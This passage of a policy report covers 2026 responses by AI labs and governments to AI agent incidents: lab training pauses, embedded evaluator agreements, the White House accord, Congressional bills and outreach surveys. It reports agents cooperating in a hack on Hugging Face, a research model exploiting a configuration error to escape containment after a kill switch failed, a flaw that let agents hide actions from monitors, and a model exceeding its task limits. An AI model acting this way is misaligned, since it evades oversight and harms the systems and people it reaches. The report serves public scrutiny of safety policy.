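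OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' open letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter opens with the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research, not with the attack, so the attack probably helped its reception more than it shaped its contents. Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry agreed that a slowdown might be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

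Within weeks, OpenAI slowed down unilaterally. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release that was not involved in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons.

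OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company reported "significant cost and delays" but gave no figures. During the pause, Altman told his followers that "great new models" were still coming soon and that only later releases would be affected. In September, OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research". The company also made rules about who may stop a run. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

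At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted cyber evaluations run by outside firms and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

### September: a resignation, an essay and a second pause

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Down To Earth reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, said publicly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Researchers had left AI companies over safety before, but legislators and people with no interest in AI heard about this resignation. *Time* put the subject on its cover, and Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credited Coxon with putting AI safety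 "in the spotlight".

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that companies admit embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone and that need not delay a model. Altman agreed with the essay the same day and pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like" access. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

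Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His view has some merit, since a company can fix a dangerous model without waiting for its competitors. But it depends on each company recognising the danger in time, and OpenAI had failed to do so in June.

Eight days after Altman's pledge, another OpenAI agent, a research model, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security improvements OpenAI had made after July proved insufficient. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch had failed.

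OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes this work, appeared on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

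Outsiders had little opportunity to judge whether the restart was safe. A day before OpenAI's post, METR and Redwood Research reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

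In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. This was probably the clearest commercial sacrifice of the period. Still, OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve the model too, since customers would not have wanted an agent that exceeded its instructions.

### Four outside evaluators

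Researchers had been asking for embedded evaluators well before the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites arguments from as early as 2024 that testing a model just before release is too late, because the model may do its worst damage inside the company months earlier. Safety also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. The July attack illustrates both points. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model, so nobody outside the company would have received it for a pre-release test.

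On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
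| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Studying what happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring records, which is much more than an API test allows. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. Apollo Research may explain publicly what it could not examine, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

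This is still much less than an employee has. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company can choose which staff some of the evaluators speak to and can withhold information from Apollo. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, and METR had also asked to investigate incidents such as the July attack. An eight-week follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027 with broader access, will help show whether the pilots lead to anything more.

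### Which advice the companies followed, and why

Every step the companies took resembled something safety researchers had already recommended. The causes in the table are judgements based on timing and the companies' statements, and most steps had more than one cause.

| Step | Earlier recommendation | Degree of uptake | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, 28 July | Coordination between rivals, as in the race model and the 2023 pause letter | Endorsed by two companies | Staff pressure |
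| OpenAI's first pause, August | Pausing when a model shows dangerous capabilities | Carried out in part | The incident, and a framework built on earlier research |
| Anthropic's partial pauses, August | Stopping risky work until safeguards improve | Carried out in part | Incidents in its own tests |
| Pledges on evaluators, 12 September | Outside assessors with employee-level access | Promised | Research for the idea, staff pressure and publicity for the timing |
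| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October | Stopping when safeguards fail | Carried out, but outsiders did not verify the fixes | A new incident |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Withholding a model that fails safety tests | Carried out | Internal test results |
| Evaluator agreements, 16 November | Embedded evaluators | Carried out in part | Publicity, legal risk and the White House accord |

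OpenAI has given inconsistent accounts of what caused its first pause. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it wrote that it had acted on its safety commitment after the incident. Both accounts may be partly true. Fortune reports that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing once a model reached the Critical level, so Astra alone might have led to some delay. But without the attack, OpenAI could more easily have interpreted its evidence about Astra as inconclusive. OpenAI also called the pause "pacing", the word used in the staff letter three weeks earlier.

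Legal risk probably mattered more in November. California sued OpenAI at about the time the company announced the evaluators, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a company culture that put growth before safety. The lawsuit can't have started the negotiations, because a departing OpenAI researcher had watched evaluators bargaining over access about six weeks earlier. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, a voluntary pledge it signed in September. The company may have wanted both better information about its models and something to show regulators and courts.

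The attack was a focusing event, like the discovery of the ozone hole, and existing proposals again made it easier to act. Researchers had already drafted conditions for a pause and described what embedded evaluators should see. But the companies largely decided for themselves how long a pause should last and how much the evaluators could see.

### How much the companies slowed down

On a favourable reading, the companies accepted restraint in 2026 that they had refused after the 2023 open letter. OpenAI stopped important training twice at its own expense, withheld a finished model and let critics examine its records. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however many weeks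 that takes. The article adds that nothing guaranteed they would take enough time.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, was less impressed. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'," he told Reuters, in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, published by The Jerusalem Post. The release dates support him. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing Astra, the model whose hacking ability had helped to justify the August pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total and each covered only part of its work, whereas the 2023 letter had asked every developer to stop for at least six months.

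Irving also thought that companies exaggerate how much the problem is one of coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should simply slow down. OpenAI gave this view some support by pausing twice without any agreement from its rivals, after the industry had said that no company could do so. But a few weeks' delay uses up only a little of a company's lead, so it doesn't show that a company could stop for six months while others continued, which is the situation in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

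The disagreement is partly about what a pause is for. OpenAI's pauses achieved something as repair work, because the second one uncovered previously unknown ways for agents to escape. They did very little to give society or safety research time to catch up with AI. OpenAI stopped mainly when its own safeguards had failed or looked inadequate, and resumed once it considered them repaired. No company stopped because AI in general was advancing too quickly, which was the concern behind both the 2023 letter and the July staff letter.

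### What happened to warnings from inside

Employees knew about the agents' behaviour weeks before the attack, but the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that managers suppressed it. The on-call staff in June apparently saw a security problem in a test that was meant to involve hacking, and did not realise why it mattered that agents were cooperating. A clear rule on when to stop would have helped more than greater courage, and OpenAI has since written one.

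Company culture may have mattered too. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, collected video statements from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The staff said their companies celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, described companies racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said it had become more divided into separate groups and harder to influence. Palisade presumably attracted people who were already worried, and nobody has measured how companies distribute praise or promotions. But these accounts fit what OpenAI's superalignment team said in 2024 about struggling to get computing power.

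The staff letter's signatories asked Washington to act and did not threaten to stop work, unlike the Google employees whose protest ended a military contract in 2018. Because the letter avoided a direct conflict with employers, executives could easily sign it. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who had coined the term "pacing", estimated that the eventual 1,386 signatories were 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. If that many had jointly refused to work on a particular training run, their employers would have faced a much harder decision.

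Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak said managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, which she had once had access to for her work. OpenAI replied that all three had repeatedly broken rules on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their contact with outside evaluators. It said it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The public evidence does not settle who was right. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' parting letter.

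Shortly before, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, colleagues may now hesitate before talking to outsiders, and the three researchers said this was already happening. Engadget reported that in 2024, current and former staff of AI companies had asked employers to promise no retaliation, an anonymous channel for warnings, tolerance of open criticism and no agreements that forbid such criticism. A rule against retaliation is hard to apply when the employee and the company disagree about why he was fired and nobody independent can examine the file.

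Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will speak freely, because staff know which records are worth requesting. Under the November agreement, OpenAI selects the people Apollo may interview. Apollo may publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An employee can therefore alert Apollo to a problem in an interview, but only if OpenAI has selected that employee.

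## September to December 2026: Governments respond to the incidents

After the summer's attacks, members of Congress proposed a series of AI safety bills but had passed none by late November. President Trump signed two executive orders on AI in September, but they concerned the government's vocabulary and its website. He responded to public alarm mainly through a voluntary accord with six companies. Among the governments discussed here, only California enacted new law on AI safety in these months. The others announced plans or held talks.

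### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord sets out four layers of control for each company, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates.

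| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
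| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". At a hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, responded that companies could simply choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The signatories acknowledged that "over time" it might make sense to turn the steps into law.

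Safety researchers had been asking for most of these measures for years. The experts surveyed in 2023, for example, favoured third-party audits, internal audit teams and board committees on risk. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. That is truer of OpenAI and Anthropic than of xAI, which the Future of Life Institute's graders gave an F in June. If xAI keeps its commitments, the accord may change its practices more than those of the other companies.

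Wang and colleagues, who scored the 2023 White House commitments, had recommended that the next voluntary commitments be precise, target the right companies, and be verifiable by the public. The accord is only slightly better than the 2023 commitments on these points.

The accord's wording is still vague. The companies promise "robust" controls without naming a test or a level of risk at which they would hold a model back. One clause is more specific and obviously reflects the summer's events. Companies must ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The December meeting set precise dates but did not settle what the standards would contain. The auditors should be in place a month before the minimum standards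 are, so at first they may have little to audit against, and the standards will be each company's internal ones. The Illinois audit law has a similar weakness, because each company writes the framework that its auditor checks.

All six companies signed the same accord, although Nvidia mainly sells chips and the other five mainly build models and products. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord. Crowell & Moring note that the accord purports to represent every company "training and deploying frontier models", and that far more companies deploy such models than train them.

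Public verification is the weakest of the three. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also sets no single testing method and creates no common, government-appointed auditor. Two companies' audits may therefore not be comparable, even if both are published. Outsiders will be able to see by January whether each company has announced a process and named an auditor, but they may never learn whether the controls work.

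The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended that rivals build trust and cooperate, but a court may treat competitors who agree to hold back a product as a cartel. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that some AI executives wanted an exemption, and he rejected the idea: "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). His suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down can also keep newcomers out. But without an exemption or a government order, a joint pause might be illegal even if every company wanted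 one.

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### Why the administration prefers self-policing

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. DuPont came fairly close when it endorsed limits on CFCs, but it expected to make money from the substitutes. The AI executives mostly wanted rules that would also bind their competitors, which makes their request less strange than Trump suggested.

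He also had an economic argument. Spending on data centres had accelerated growth and raised the stock market, and AI-related shares fell worldwide after the executives called for a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Rivalry with China underlay this position. Trump said that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, saw no conflict between safety and the race, and thought Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

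Trump argued that existing legal authorities gave officials adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Those tools are better suited to punishing harm than to preventing it, and it is unclear whether they apply when an AI agent breaks the law without being told to. Hawley thought federal hacking laws should cover AI companies, but he still proposed new legislation to let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

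The best arguments for self-policing are probably speed and expertise. The companies signed the accord while Congress was still negotiating, and they employ most of the people who can tell whether a monitor works. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing", because the hacking incidents would have worse consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the risk. The accord is hard to defend against Pascal's point about the race. A company that spends more on controls than its rivals still falls behind them, and the signatories accepted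 no common minimum that would prevent this.

In December, Senator Elizabeth Warren's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive about a security scandal involving chip exports to China. Warren later cited Nvidia as proof that technology executives cannot police themselves, but a scandal about chip exports is little evidence of how well AI developers test their models.

### Congress before the election

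In mid-September the House had one week left before a recess that lasted until after the elections on 3 November, and Johnson signalled that it would not act on AI that week. Senators still tried to pass a bill, although none could become law before the elections without the House.

| Proposal | What it would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Have the government assess frontier models before release | Not passed by late November |
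| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Require a kill switch controlled by the company | One senator blocked it on 16 September |
| Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Make developers show they take reasonable precautions | Talks had stalled by 29 September |
| Liability bill (Hawley) | Make companies pay for damage by recklessly designed agents | Announced in September |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders and Casar) | Ban its development permanently | Announced in September |
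| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside review | Introduced in July, under revision in November |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require more of developers than most. According to *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, a developer would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it, and the department would judge how likely various "adverse scenarios" were. Reason opposes the bill and claims it would let the department nationalise the technology. In September the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that the agents' attacks had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and this one also lacked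 time in the House and a president likely to sign it.

On 16 September, Republican senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass his kill-switch bill, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote if nobody objects. He had told reporters that a broader AI law "would be impossible" before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis" (News, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

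Drafting can largely fix Paul's worry about scope, for instance with a threshold of computing power like the one in California's SB 53. Neither man seems to have raised a more serious problem with the bill, which is that a legal duty to have a switch does not ensure that the switch works. Four days later, one failed at OpenAI. By 1 October another Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, while two of his bills on other subjects passed the Senate (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

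The most promising negotiations involved Thune, Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". The negotiators were also considering how the government might block the release of a model it considered unsafe, with the courts involved and the company able to challenge the decision. Republican leaders were now discussing a measure similar to the ban on unreasonably risky releases that governors had kept out of law in California and New York.

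The talks had stalled by 29 September, the day of the accord. Cruz said that the parties did not yet agree and that committee work would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. His proposal is narrower than ordinary product liability, because it would make a company liable when it designed its agents "in a reckless fashion", whereas someone hurt by a defective product can often win without proving recklessness. Liability might still make companies more careful about the kind of damage seen in July, which somebody can measure and sue over. But it does little to deter a catastrophe that the company could never pay for, as Baum had argued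 about punishment in general. At the same hearing, Chris Painter, METR's president, proposed a less demanding step, asking government and companies to publish more about models' capabilities, safeguards and unwanted behaviour. Several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, announcing a bill on 3 September to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary defines it as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate people, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Most researchers use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability, so under the first half of this definition the bill would also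 ban AGI. The ban would need a test for when a system matches a human, and experts have not agreed on one. In one of his September orders, Trump also told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and to draft a legal definition within 60 days, which could make a bill to ban superintelligence sound like a bill to ban AI.

### The FRONTIER Act and preemption

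In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft law on AI. They split it into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. The House science committee approved its share in July, but none of the bills had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

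The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is the part that deals with catastrophic risk. Companies training frontier models would have to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. A new under secretary of commerce would license those organisations, which neither the accord nor the state laws on safety frameworks provide for. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could therefore impose a pause, but only in an emergency and only if officials learned of the danger in time. OpenAI itself did not connect its agents to the July attack until a week after it ended.

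Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, but after the election Trahan began rewriting the act instead. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. It might also go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico.

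One of the changes concerned preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the federal law would take over the subjects covered by the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Her revised version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so states could add to the federal minimum. The Cruz–Klobuchar talks had also included preemption, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

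The White House wants to keep states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states with AI laws he considered burdensome. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, arguing that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would weaken American companies. Six Democratic senators responded with a bill to cancel the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026). Brian Schatz, who led the group, said that Congress should get AI regulation right but that states must not be punished for acting in the meantime.

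The patchwork argument for preemption is reasonable in principle but weaker in this case. A company trains one frontier model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect regulate everyone, and federal agencies have more technical staff than most states. But the three frontier safety laws are similar, and OpenAI had told Illinois legislators that matching state laws could set a national direction. The argument is also much stronger when a federal rule would replace the state ones. Trump wanted preemption but showed no interest in a new federal safety law. Preemption without such a law would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

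Preemption is also the main thing Congress can offer the industry in exchange for real obligations. A company gains a lot from a single national law and much less from a national minimum with stricter state rules on top. Trahan's revision protects the state laws, but the bill may lose Republican and industry support as a result. Legislators had still not settled the question of preemption on 4 December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

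### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they can choose which bills come to a vote and can summon AI executives to testify. To pass laws, they will still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and overriding a veto by Trump would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

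Their leaders had not agreed on how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own committees' authority. In the meantime, members of both parties set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, an informal group with no power to approve bills. It had more than two dozen members in November, and its three leaders include Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-written a House bill on kill switches. The members plan to help draft legislation and, when an AI system malfunctions, to quickly gather facts for Congress from contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. This could be useful if companies answer the caucus's questions, because in July Congress had depended largely on OpenAI's own account.

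Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They conclude that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy", though its shape is unclear. The poll is weak evidence that voters wanted measures on AGI safety. It asked about AI and data centres together, and many people dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to dangerous models, such as higher electricity bills or a huge building near their homes. Opposition to the centres was local and came from both parties. People who voted for the jobs a data centre would bring could also have said that the subject weighed heavily. And a voter who does fear AI might want protection for children or workers and have no opinion on audits of frontier models. A September poll reported by AP is more relevant because it asked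 about AI alone, and 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast".

Opposition to data centres could slow AI development whatever its motive, because frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power. It could also move the construction elsewhere. Trump complained in September that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. A data centre in Finland can train the same model, and a local zoning decision doesn't require anyone to test it.

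### California's laws and lawsuit

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed legislation creating a process to validate AI auditors. The accord, the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law all depend on independent auditors, who need to be vetted. California's process could supply part of what the accord lacks if the six companies choose auditors validated through it, but the accord doesn't require them to. This is an unusual case on the ladder of uptake, because the state is preparing people to check a safeguard before it requires the safeguard. In November Newsom's experts released more restrictive advice, on emergency shutdowns and capping recursive self-improvement, but it remained a recommendation.

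A court may take years to decide whether the allegations in the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI are true. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which an auditor hired under the accord cannot do. The suit also lends some support to Trump's claim that governments already have tools to act against AI companies, although he presumably did not mean state lawsuits. Other states may also sue. In November, Democrats won the office of attorney general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas and took full control of six more state governments. Crowell & Moring observed in October that state attorneys general, federal regulators and private plaintiffs were investigating AI companies more aggressively.

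### Talks with China and at the United Nations

The leading developers' offers to slow down depended on Chinese companies doing the same, and only governments can arrange that. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

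An incident channel is a modest but sensible step. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese system as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Regular talks might also reduce the hostility that, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, makes rivals cut corners. But neither government agreed to limit what its companies train, and neither had a way to inspect the other's laboratories, so a promise to slow down would be hard to trust.

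Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had briefed the UN Security Council two days before the announcement. The council can bind every member state, which no AI summit has been able to do, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so in practice any international limit on AGI has to start with those two governments. Trump's case against American regulation relies heavily on his belief that China will not hold back, and the dialogue gives his officials a chance to test that belief.

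## What outreach has changed, and how to weigh it against technical work

By late 2026 nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, senators were drafting safety bills, and AI executives were discussing a slowdown. The public may have begun to listen to people who had warned about AGI for years, but opinion might also have shifted without any outreach, because AI agents had attacked real companies and many workers had begun to fear for their jobs. Few studies separate the effect of outreach from the effects of these other causes.

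### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked authors at leading machine-learning conferences whether society should give AI safety research more priority. In 2016, 49 per cent said it should, and by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, 69 per cent did. During those years safety researchers held the Asilomar meeting and restated their problems in terms machine-learning specialists recognised. AI also improved greatly, which may have worried researchers more than any argument.

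*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a later survey of what researchers knew about the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

The paper's abstract reports that 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the detailed results give 77. Only 17 per cent thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned commits a person to little, so the first result is weaker evidence of successful outreach than it looks. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 42 per cent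 that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered each question, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that those risks are generally overstated.

Field also asked how well respondents knew particular ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom's paperclip maker resists being switched off for this reason. In the results, 21 per cent of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, though the abstract describes this figure as the share who had heard of it. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. More respondents, 47 per cent, knew the alignment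 problem well or fairly well.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risks. Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, and recommends that advocates start by explaining the basic concepts. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

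It also doesn't show that learning the concept changes anyone's mind. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about it. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample know the term from their work and were far more worried than everyone else, which would produce some correlation even if learning the term had persuaded nobody. Since nine out of ten people did not reply, the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject.

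The survey included a better test of persuasion, in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, written by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the warnings did not clearly do better than the magazine article. Only 87 people got this far, or about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about the slower influence of respected colleagues, which Baum had recommended.

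Researchers' career choices may be better evidence than their survey answers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Universities have also become more welcoming. David Krueger, a professor, says most academics considered the subject "very fringe" until quite recently. Outreach probably contributed to this change, but so did good salaries and the success of AI.

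### Officials

Most information about briefing legislators comes from the groups that do it. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, few of whom had known much about the danger from AI. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

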